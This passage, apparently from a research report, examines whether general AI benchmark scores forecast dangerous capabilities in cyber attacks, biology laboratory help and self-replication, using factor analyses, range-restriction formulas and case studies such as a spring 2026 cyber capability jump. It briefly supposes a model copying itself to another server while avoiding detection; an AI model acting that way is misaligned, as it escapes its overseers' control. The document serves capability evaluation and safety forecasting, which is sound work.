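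Most dangerous tasks probably fall in between, because they combine trained and untrained skills. A model that tries to copy itself to another server has to write code and use a command line, which developers train for, but it may also have to obtain money and avoid detection. If success depended equally on a trained skill with a loading of .9 and an unrelated untrained skill, its correlation with the general score would be about .64. The general score would then explain 40% of the variance in success, compared with 81% if success depended on the trained skill alone. So even in the contingent world, general scores can forecast a dangerous capability to the extent that it draws on skills developers have been improving.

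The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a similar account of human intelligence in 1916. He argued that mental tests correlate because each draws on a sample of many small processes, and the samples overlap. On this view, test scores share a statistical general factor even though the mind has no general ability. Krakauer applies the distinction to AI. The factor might reflect a mechanism that models share, such as their architecture, or it might reflect shared training texts and the fact that later models are better.

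Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because concentrating on coding and computer use had not also made Anthropic's models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training material is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if improvement in one area spread easily to others. It is not decisive, because such training might still generalise well. The Claude component also describes only models available in late 2025, and a developer can change its priorities.

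A direct test would check whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual correlate with general capability. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, so the well-known "unusual" benchmarks are a biased sample.

### Zhu's analysis of a single leaderboard

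Zhu's study is the most careful so far, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed before the analysis. One organisation ran all the benchmarks in the same way, which avoids the mixture of test conditions in Epoch AI's data. Excluding models and benchmarks with too few results left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, but the main analysis used only the 96 configurations with complete scores.

Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with several steps. They cover professional assignments, work in a computer terminal, banking procedures and customer service with software tools. Zhu asked whether they measure something the academic benchmarks do not. An evaluator could ask the same about tests of dangerous capabilities, many of which also require a model to act over several steps.

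All pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of .79. The first principal component explained 79% of the total variance, and parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor. To measure how dominant this factor was, Zhu extracted three factors and found that the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which excludes variance specific to single benchmarks.

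Newer models tend to score higher on everything, and a model's release date explained about half the variance in its position on the first factor. Zhu therefore subtracted from each score the part that release date predicted and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which corresponds to a share from 80% down to 42%. Release date could therefore have almost no effect on the factor's dominance or a large one. Zhu does not regard the part of the scores linked to release date as mere error, because later models really are better.

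The first factor's exact share also depends on technical choices. With only one configuration per underlying model (89 models), the first factor held 90% of the common variance before the adjustment and 24 points less after it. An analysis based on ranks instead of scores gave 94.5%. The first factor was dominant in every version, so that finding is much more secure than any particular percentage.

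The four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded most heavily on the same factor, but so did two other benchmarks, one of coding and one of knowledge. The three factors also correlated strongly with one another.

Zhu then predicted the scores on each of the four economic benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks, and tested the predictions only on models that were not used to fit them. The table shows the share of variance explained, averaged over the four economic benchmarks, with the best statistical method for each set of predictors.

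| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First factor alone | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors and other facts about the model | 80% |

A simple average was a very good predictor, equivalent to a correlation of .88. Using three factors raised the correlation to .90 and reduced the typical prediction error by about 9%. R² rose by .037, compared with an average gain of .022 from specific abilities in the Air Force studies. The first factor alone predicted poorly, which is surprising given its 74.5% share. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction, which may partly explain the result. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who wants a general score for forecasting would do better with an average than with a factor score of this kind.

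The advantage of three factors held for two linear methods, ridge regression and the elastic net. With ridge regression, three factors reduced the mean squared error by .037, with a 95% interval from .019 to .055. But with two methods based on decision trees, three factors increased the error, by .23 with random forests and by .18 with gradient boosting. The tree methods predicted less well than ridge regression even from the simple average. They can represent complicated relations but need many cases to do so reliably, and there were only 96, so the reversal probably has more to do with these methods than with the structure of the scores. Still, the gain is less convincing because it depends on the choice of method, which Zhu had not made in advance.

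The 77% figure may also be somewhat optimistic. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark with the other three still among the predictors. A general index may contain no benchmarks closely related to a test of dangerous capabilities, so predicting that test would be more like leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once, which Zhu did not try. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better on average, so the gain reflects information that a single index misses across the whole set and is not specific to economic tasks.

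### Is the general factor just model size?

Language models improve predictably as developers increase their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If size raises performance on every task, size alone will produce a general factor. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor found in earlier studies reflected model size.

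Kearns analysed open models' results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks, from a public leaderboard. An ordinary factor analysis found a single factor that explained 72% of the common variance and closely tracked parameter count. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict scores from parameter count. After subtracting these predictions, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48.

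Kearns proposes an alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, in which a model's size influences several underlying capabilities, and these produce the benchmark scores with some measurement error. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out the influence of size, while scaling-law methods, which predict performance from size or from principal components of benchmark scores, ignore measurement error. Kearns's model fitted the data better than factor analysis without requiring a dominant factor, and it predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method.

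This weakens the case for a single ability somewhat, but the average correlation after the adjustment is still substantial, at .48. By the formula above, the first component would still hold about half the variance in a set of two dozen tasks. Larger models may also do better on all tasks because they are more capable, in which case adjusting for size removes part of the ability. If size also makes models more dangerous, an evaluator who wants to forecast a dangerous capability has no reason to adjust for it.

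This adjustment is usually impossible for the newest models because their developers do not publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. Among 58 models with estimates of training computation, adjusting for both computation and date did not weaken the first factor any further than adjusting for date alone.

### Has the factor weakened over time?

Krakauer used principal components to follow the general factor through successive generations of models. On five well-known benchmarks, the first component held 90% of the variance among 19 models, and 77% after an adjustment for release date. Krakauer also analysed four of the benchmarks separately in each of four periods:

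| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 into 2025 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first *reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that performance then began to split into depth of search, at which reasoning models excel, and breadth of recall, which depends more on scale.

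The idea is plausible, but the evidence is very thin, as Krakauer acknowledges. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated, and usually much more. With three models, the minimum is half. A fall from 80% to 64% between groups of seven and four models could easily be chance. In Zhu's mid-2026 analysis of a much larger set of models, the first component explained 79% of the variance. That analysis used different benchmarks and models from several periods, so the factor could still be weaker among models of the same age, but there is no sign of a general collapse.

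After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that two pairs still correlated positively: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (.53). Most of the other correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden by the general factor.

Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. A high remainder on one benchmark means lower ones on the others, and the average correlation among them will be about −.25 even if models have no special strengths. Krakauer's average was −.24. The two positive pairs are more interesting, but one was unstable. The remaining correlation between mathematics and science fell from .92 in the second period to .13 in the third.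 Krakauer concludes that the broad division between reasoning and routine execution probably reflects something about how the models work, while the finer groupings depend on which models are in the sample.

### Demand profiles

Researchers can decide in advance which abilities to measure, instead of looking for factors in a table of scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this with ADeLe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

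The method rates 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written scoring guides, and they tested 15 AI models on the same questions. Unlike an ECI value, a model's ability score on any of these demands does not depend on which other models are in the dataset.

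A profile of abilities can explain a particular failure by showing a weakness that a general score would hide. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model should fail because its second ability is too low, even though its abilities add up to 9 and the task's demands add up to only 5.

The profiles also give some evidence against a single underlying ability. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models did better on logical and quantitative tasks and, more surprisingly, on tasks about people's thoughts. Small models trained on the outputs of a reasoning model scored fairly well on reasoning but poorly on knowledge. Developers can therefore raise some abilities much more than others, as they would in Epoch AI's contingent world.

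Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier for each model to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. The classifier used the question's demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two classifiers that used the question's text, one working from numerical representations of the words and the other a language model they had trained for this task. They measured accuracy by the *AUROC*, the probability that a classifier gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one the model got wrong. Random guessing gives .50 and perfect ranking gives 1.

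| Classifier | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | .84 | .81 |
| Trained language model | .84 | .79 |
| Word representations | .81 | .74 |

When Zhou and colleagues left out entire benchmarks, the AUROC for demand ratings fell to .75, and the other two classifiers did much worse. The estimated probabilities remained fairly accurate, with an average error of about four percentage points.

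A general score ranks models, whereas the classifier ranks questions for one model, so these results do not show that 18 abilities forecast better than one general score. A model's average score is the same for every question, so it has an AUROC of .50 by definition. A fairer test would compare the 18 abilities with a single rating of each question's overall difficulty, which the main comparisons did not include. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the demands predicted success nearly as well as the full set, so a useful profile may need far fewer than 18 abilities.

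Demand profiles are attractive for predicting dangerous capabilities because an evaluator can rate a task without running it. A description of an attack on a power company's network might be enough to estimate its demands, and a model's profile would then show which of those demands the model could not yet meet. But predictive accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, the kind an evaluator would now most want to test. The AUROC for these models fell by .05 to .11, compared with .01 to .06 for the others. A real attack would also place the highest levels of demand on a model and require it to act over many steps, but few of the questions did either.

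## Do the correlations hold among models released at the same time?

Personnel researchers usually have to estimate a test's validity from workers who are too similar, because the employer has already rejected the weakest applicants. Researchers who study AI benchmarks tend to have samples that vary too much, because they combine models from several years, and a model from 2023 does worse than one from 2026 at almost everything. Two benchmarks can then correlate strongly even if they rank this year's models quite differently.

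### Correlations across several years

Epoch AI calculated the correlation between each pair of 15 benchmarks, and the median was .73. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their scores, because the relation between two benchmarks is often not a straight line. Epoch AI then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was .79 for pairs from the same category and .68 for pairs from different ones, so a benchmark's subject made surprisingly little difference. The median correlation with the ECI was .90, but that figure is raised by the fact that each benchmark is used to calculate the ECI.

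Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of two neighbours, their rank correlation falls from 1 to .90, and even .90 is not statistically significant with so few models. The median across all pairs is steadier than any single correlation, but it does not remove a bias that most of the pairs share.

Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart can inflate correlations between benchmarks. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same way. Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from other benchmarks' rankings. In a shorter account of the same analysis, Epoch AI says that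 wide release windows help explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ, such as METR's time horizons and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Release date alone predicts general capability well over a long period. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a general score has a rank correlation of .88 with release date across 757 models. A dangerous skill that has also improved every year will correlate with such a score, even if the two have nothing else in common.

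### From .73 to .31

The formula for range restriction also works for a narrower group, for which U is below 1. Suppose that a general score correlates .73 with some skill across models from several years, and that models released at the same time have 30% of the pooled spread in general scores. The correlation among these contemporaries is

(.30 × .73) / √(1 + .73² × (.30² − 1)) = .219 / .718 = .31

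The variance explained falls from 53% to 9%.

It may be easier to think in terms of pairs. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model with the higher general score also has more of the skill is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. For two models chosen at random, this is 76% when r is .73 and 60% when r is .31. A coin toss would be right half the time.

The 30% is an assumption, but Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. It lists ECI values for 230 models released between early 2023 and August 2026. The ECI values of the 53 models released in the last six months of that period have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The table compares this with the standard deviations of three pooled groups and applies the formula to the median correlation between two benchmarks (.73) and between a benchmark and the ECI (.90).

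| Pooled group | Standard deviation | Share left among the 53 | .73 becomes | .90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2023 | 21 | 26% | .27 | .47 |
| Models since 2024 | 16 | 34% | .34 | .57 |
| Models since 2025 | 7.5 | 72% | .61 | .83 |

So 30% is realistic when the pooled group goes back to 2023 or 2024, but far too low when it starts in 2025. Age explains only part of the wide spread, since many of the early models were small open ones, with scores as low as 54 when GPT-4 had 126. Epoch AI's 15 benchmarks cover different periods, so no single correction fits all of their correlations.

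Scores vary much less among the leading models, with a standard deviation of only 2 points for the ten highest scorers of those six months. Even a pooled correlation of .90 would fall to between .19 and .48 among these ten, depending on which models were pooled. Each of their scores also has a 90% interval of roughly 3 points either way. Part of that uncertainty would shift all their scores together, but the rest makes their order doubtful.

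### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that the slope between the two scores is the same within a release period as across all periods. This assumption fails if developers improve two unrelated skills at the same pace. Suppose both skills rise by 10 points a year for four years, and models released on the same date vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently for each skill. The pooled correlation is .84, and the formula predicts .53 among models released on the same date, but the true correlation among them is zero. This would be an extreme case of what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately.

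The formula can therefore overestimate the correlation, so it is better to measure the correlation after removing the effect of time. After Zhu adjusted for release date, one dominant factor remained. Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from the scores on each of five benchmarks. The trend accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, and the average correlation among the remainders was .71. Krakauer compares this with .82 before the adjustment, although the first component's 90% share of the variance implies that the original average was nearer .87. From .87, the formula predicts between .69 and .80, so the slope stayed fairly stable in these data. But there were only 19 models, and removing the trend left at least half of the original standard deviation, which is far more than separates today's leading models.

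*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) provides a more recent test. Its data include 44 AI systems released within about half a year of each other. The systems' published scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs in the right order on a given benchmark. By the formula for pairs, this corresponds to a correlation of about .86, much higher than .31 and close to the .83 in the last row of the table.

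The difference is probably because scores on many benchmarks together predict better than a score on one, and because a group of 44 systems from different developers includes weak models as well as strong ones. Shan and colleagues also asked a language model to estimate each system's accuracy from its name and a few public facts, and the results suggest that many of the pairs were easy to order. The model ordered the new systems better than release date did, but only because of how it ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems relative to the rest. Within either group, it did no better than release date.

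It is harder to predict which of two similar models will score higher. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compared recent models from the upper half of a leaderboard that ranked within three places of each other. A general score built from eight benchmarks matched their order on a ninth better than a score built from four, so a broad index still has some value for similar models. But near the top of a benchmark's scale, chance can decide the order. Among models with at least 171 correct answers out of 180, some pairs that differed by one answer changed places when measured again.

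### The next generation and today's leaders

An evaluator who wants to know whether the next generation of models will be more dangerous than the last should keep the time trend, because it includes real progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models' release dates with their success at the study's largest compute budget. It uses Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both measures minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

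| Benchmark | Tau with release date |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity exercises | .94 |
| FrontierMath | .87 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | .41 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | .07 |

In the cybersecurity exercises, the newer model did better in about 97% of pairs. We can reasonably expect the next generation to do better still, even without knowing whether general ability is the cause. For health advice, release date barely predicted which model did better. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the dangerous skill has been rising with general scores.

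Since September 2024, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year. That is more than two and a half times the standard deviation of ECI among the 53 recent models, so successive generations differ much more than models released around the same time typically do.

To decide which of today's leading models is most dangerous, an evaluator needs the correlation among those models, and the pooled figure can be badly misleading. Suppose a laboratory has time to run a long test of autonomous replication on only one of two new models, whose ECI values are 159 and 161. The two-point gap is within the margin of error, so even a pooled correlation of .90 gives little reason to test the second model rather than the first. The ranking would not last long either. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top-ranked model on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024,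 and a model typically kept first place for about seven weeks. The index rises by 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, which is as large as the gap between the two models.

Benchmarks can rank the same models differently even when one dimension explains most of the variance in scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one component explained 95% of the variance. But the rankings of ten models on two benchmarks for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities correlated only weakly (tau = .29). For benchmarks on identifying attackers, the correlation was .24. These disagreements coincided with differences in how the benchmarks extracted and scored answers. An evaluator who used only one benchmark might mistake a quirk of its scoring for a difference in hacking skill.

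### Forecasting a stronger model

The range restriction formula estimates a correlation for a wider group than the one studied by assuming that the observed line continues with the same scatter around it. A company can check this assumption by hiring some applicants with lower scores than usual. Researchers cannot do the same for a new leading model, because its general score is higher than that of every model for which anyone has results, and no correction supplies the missing observations.

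Before reasoning models arrived, the highest ECI score rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives about 144, but the best model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 162. When the index came out, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, an 18-point error means a more than tenfold difference in the length of task a model can complete. A forecaster who waits for the new model's general score avoids this extrapolation error, but still has to guess how the score translates into a dangerous skill at a level nobody has observed.

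Research on scale offers a better shape than a straight line. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that training computation predicts benchmark performance moderately well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) considers the hypothesis that scores on different benchmarks all follow S-shaped curves as training computation increases. If so, two benchmarks have an approximately straight-line relation after each score p, written as a fraction, has been converted to its *logit*:

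logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that a dangerous task is 4 logits harder than an ordinary benchmark, and that the two curves are equally steep. Their scores then correspond as follows:

| Ordinary benchmark | Dangerous task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 88% | 12% |
| 95% | 26% |
| 98% | 47% |

Success at the dangerous task seems to rise suddenly, although the underlying ability improves smoothly. The ordinary benchmark is also least informative when the forecast matters most, because a difference of only three points near its maximum score corresponds to the difference between a 26% and a 47% success rate on the dangerous task. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were already saturated, meaning they no longer distinguished well between the best models. An index such as the ECI can add harder benchmarks, but a forecast that relies on a few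 familiar ones will become less accurate as models approach the maximum score.

Tasks with many steps can produce even sharper gains. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete the attack 11% of the time (0.8^10). Its chance of completing the attack rises to 35% if it succeeds at 90% of steps, and to 90% if it succeeds at 99% of them. A straight line through the results of weak models would miss most of this rise. The rise may be less abrupt in real attacks, because a model can often notice a failed step and try again.

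Fitting the S-shaped curve requires some successes, though. If every model so far has scored zero on a replication test, the results show that the task is hard for them but not how much harder it is than the benchmarks, or how steeply success will rise. The correlation with general scores is also undefined, because the outcome has no variance. The next model might score zero too, or succeed half the time.

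A model can also score zero because the evaluator allowed too little computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* defines a model's onset as the smallest compute budget at which it succeeds on more than 5% of tasks. Newer models tended to have a lower onset on every benchmark. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test with a larger budget before treating a zero as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

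### How many independent models are there?

All these estimates depend on the number of models, which overstates the amount of evidence because the models are not independent. Statistical formulas usually assume independent cases, an assumption that employees in a validity study roughly meet. Most AI models share training text and build on their predecessors. Some developers also train one model on another's outputs, called *distillation*, so the second may inherit the first one's strengths and gaps.

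Sometimes several cases are the same model. One table from Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 with five settings for how long it reasons, and all five rows have the same ECI. A researcher who treated the rows as five models would count one general score five times.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For a correlation between two scores, it is roughly

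n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

Here n is the number of models and m is the family size, averaged over models. For each score, ρ measures how alike two models from the same family are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two models and 1 if they are identical. If a table has 50 rows, made up of ten models at five settings each, and ρ is .95 for both scores, the rows contain about as much information as 11 independent models.

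The 53 recent models in Epoch AI's data came from 13 developers, including ten models from OpenAI and nine from Alibaba. The average model belongs to a family of about six. If ρ were .70 for both scores, which is only a guess, the effective sample size would be about 15. For an observed correlation of .31, the 95% interval would run from .04 to .54 with 53 independent models, but from −.24 to .71 with 15, so an evaluator couldn't be sure that the relation was positive.

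Including related models does not always change the result. In Zhu's analysis, using three factors instead of one average reduced error by .038 with one configuration per model and by .037 with all configurations. Duplicates are easy to remove, but nobody outside the developers knows how much training data two models share. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* points out that when the same language model grades several benchmarks, its grading tendencies may also account for part of their correlations.

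A small effective sample is especially harmful when a forecast goes beyond the observed scores, because an error in the slope matters more the further the line extends. For a model z standard deviations above the average of those studied, the typical forecast error is larger than the scatter around the line by a factor of

√(1 + 1/n + z²/(n − 1))

If z is 3, the error is 9% larger with 53 independent models and 31% larger with 15, even if the relation stays linear.

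Related models can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. If a researcher tests the method on randomly held-out rows of a table, the training rows may include a held-out model at another setting, or its immediate predecessor. It is fairer to hold out all of one developer's models, or to fit the method to models released before a certain date and predict the later ones. The second test is closer to an evaluator's task, because the later models usually include some stronger than any in the training data.

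## How well do general scores forecast cyber, biological and self-replication skills?

To check whether general scores forecast a dangerous skill, researchers need results on that skill from many models, including some released after the forecast. Cybersecurity comes closest to meeting this need. Computers can mark most hacking exercises, so developers and governments have run them on many leading models. Laboratory work and self-replication are much harder to test.

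### A separate score for cyber skill

To calculate a domain-specific ECI, Epoch AI takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

To build the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first refits its general index with 34 cybersecurity benchmarks added, because the index contains almost none. This joint fit uses a single capability value to account for all of a model's scores, and the estimated difficulty of each cyber benchmark depends on those values. The method therefore builds in some agreement between the Cyber ECI and the general ECI, so a high correlation between them would be only weak evidence that general ability predicts hacking ability.

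Like the general index, every domain index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If hacking skill improved three times as much as mathematical skill between these two models, both indexes would still rise by 20 points, so Epoch AI warns against using the domain indexes to compare long-run progress in different domains. They can still reveal a sudden jump, because a model unusually good at hacking will score above the trend line for earlier models.

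Measuring tasks by how long they take a human avoids the scaling problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long an expert would need for the cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it found that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR's doubling time for software engineering over a similar period was about 4.2 months. Cyber skill therefore seems to have grown about as fast as software skill, as we would expect if both depend on the same general improvement. But AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months, so the cyber figure is not very stable.

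### The cyber jump of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies in a programme for securing important software. Anthropic described the model as a leap in cyber skills. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, the Cyber ECI, and compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Cyber ECI rises at roughly the general index's pace of 14 points a year, so a seven-month lead equals about 8 points.

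Some sceptics had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, whose performance was close to GPT-5.5's. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also so near the maximum that they could hardly separate strong models. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests. On a set of complete attack scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 in 36.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro never succeeded.

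The evidence for a jump is much better for exploiting known software flaws, which most of the benchmarks test, than for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding flaws that could still separate the best models, so it looked at real-world vulnerability reports. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, and companies that search harder will find more flaws with any good model.

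The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had already used several AI scanners before they received results from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. A single cyber score would therefore give a misleading forecast to a company that mainly wants to know how many new flaws a model will find.

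The seven-month lead would be specific to cyber only if Mythos Preview were less far ahead in other fields. Epoch AI's analysis measures the lead against the cyber trend alone, and the early version of the model has no general ECI, but there is a hint in other models' general scores. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a rise of 14 points a year from there gives about 162 in June 2026, which matches the highest general ECI at the time. A general jump of seven months would have produced a score of about 170.

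So the best general scores show no jump as large as the cyber one. But the 162 was Claude Fable 5's score, and Mythos Preview may have been well ahead of the trend in other fields too. An evaluator who followed only the general trend would have expected better hacking in spring 2026, but probably not this much better. Both models also exceeded AISI's own cyber trend, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark an isolated break or the start of faster growth.

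### From the ECI to time horizons

Researchers have tested the ECI most directly against METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found a correlation of .92 with the horizons of held-out models, but their sample covered several years. If the general scores of models released at the same time have 30% of the spread in the full sample, the range restriction formula reduces .92 to about .58. The index should therefore forecast the growth of time horizons much better than it ranks current models by time horizon.

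A rough check supports the first half of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The highest ECI rose by about 23 points in those 20 months. At Epoch AI's original rate of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that implies 4.7 doublings, or a horizon about 25 times as long.

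The close match is partly luck, because time horizons are far less precise than they look. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the older task set, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

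The rate of 5 points per doubling also can't hold for tasks of every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes the conversion more reasonable for today's long tasks.

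The bigger problem is the criterion the scores are tested against. METR's tasks are mostly software-based, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates in other fields but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. The agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is almost two years of progress at the recent pace. The companies measured different work in different ways, so the exact ratio means little, but overestimation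 is consistent with METR's warning about messy tasks.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap when testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. General scores can therefore closely forecast results on well-defined software exercises and still overestimate performance on tasks that nobody has fully specified. Real attacks differ from cyber exercises in some of the same ways.

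### Biology

A general score should predict performance on biology questions well, because they resemble the science questions in general benchmarks and even benchmarks from different subjects correlate strongly. It is harder to predict from a model's answers how well it can help someone in a laboratory.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for a series of increasingly practical skills:

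| Skill | When models first succeeded |
|---|---|
| Beating specialists on open-ended biology questions | Early 2024 |
| Beating specialists at solving laboratory problems described in text | Mid-2024 |
| Writing a feasible laboratory protocol | Late 2024 |
| Beating specialists at solving laboratory problems shown in pictures | Mid-2025 |
| Designing a plasmid (a ring of DNA) from start to finish | Still struggling in 2025 |

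General scores rose throughout this period. The highest ECI gained roughly 15 points between the first and fourth successes, as estimated from the growth rates in the previous section. A forecaster who knew the general score could have expected models to gain all of these skills eventually, but predicting when would also have required knowing how hard each skill was for models. That is difficult to guess from how hard it is for people. For example, a novice can look at a dish and describe what is growing in it long before they can answer specialist questions, but models learned to answer the specialist questions first.

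Comparing models with specialists can also mislead. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher (about 61%). But the specialists also had years of laboratory practice, so their scores are a sign of practical skill that they acquired along with the knowledge. A model can acquire the knowledge alone, and its higher score does not imply greater practical skill. Personnel psychologists would say that the test's validity in one population does not carry over to another.

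Trials with people measure something closer to the outcome that matters. In the protocol-writing study mentioned earlier, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.7 times as high in the AI group as in the group with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

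Results from actual laboratory work are less consistent. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But participants chose how much to use it, and the more determined ones may have both used it more and worked more carefully. The randomised 153-person trial avoids this problem and found no significant effect, though it could have missed a modest one.

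A forecast can weaken quickly when it depends on an intermediate test. Suppose a general score correlates .90 with scores on biology questions, and those scores correlate .50 with how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. If the general score predicts laboratory help only through the questions, its correlation with that help is .90 × .50, or .45. It explains 81% of the variance in question scores but only 20% of the variance in laboratory help. The .50 is invented, and estimating it would require laboratory trials with many different models, each of which can take more than a hundred people.

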